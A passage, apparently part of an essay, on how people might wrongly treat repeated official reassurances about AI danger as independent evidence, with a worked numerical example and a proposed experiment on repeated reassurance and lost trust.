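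In the invented example, a second "safe" from the same officials should not change a listener's estimate of the danger if the officials are only repeating their first judgement. But a listener who treats each statement by the candid agency as independent evidence would lower the estimate from 10 percent to 2.2 percent after one statement, 0.4 percent after two and less than 0.1 percent after three. If people make that mistake, a long campaign could cause far more complacency than any single message. Repetition might equally make people suspicious, especially if they have heard similar promises before.

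Researchers could test part of this within a year. They could randomly assign volunteers to receive the same official reassurance about AI either once or every month, and later tell half of each group about a real warning that the same officials had received. Comparing the groups would show whether repeated reassurance makes people calmer, and whether it makes them lose more trust when they learn of the warning.
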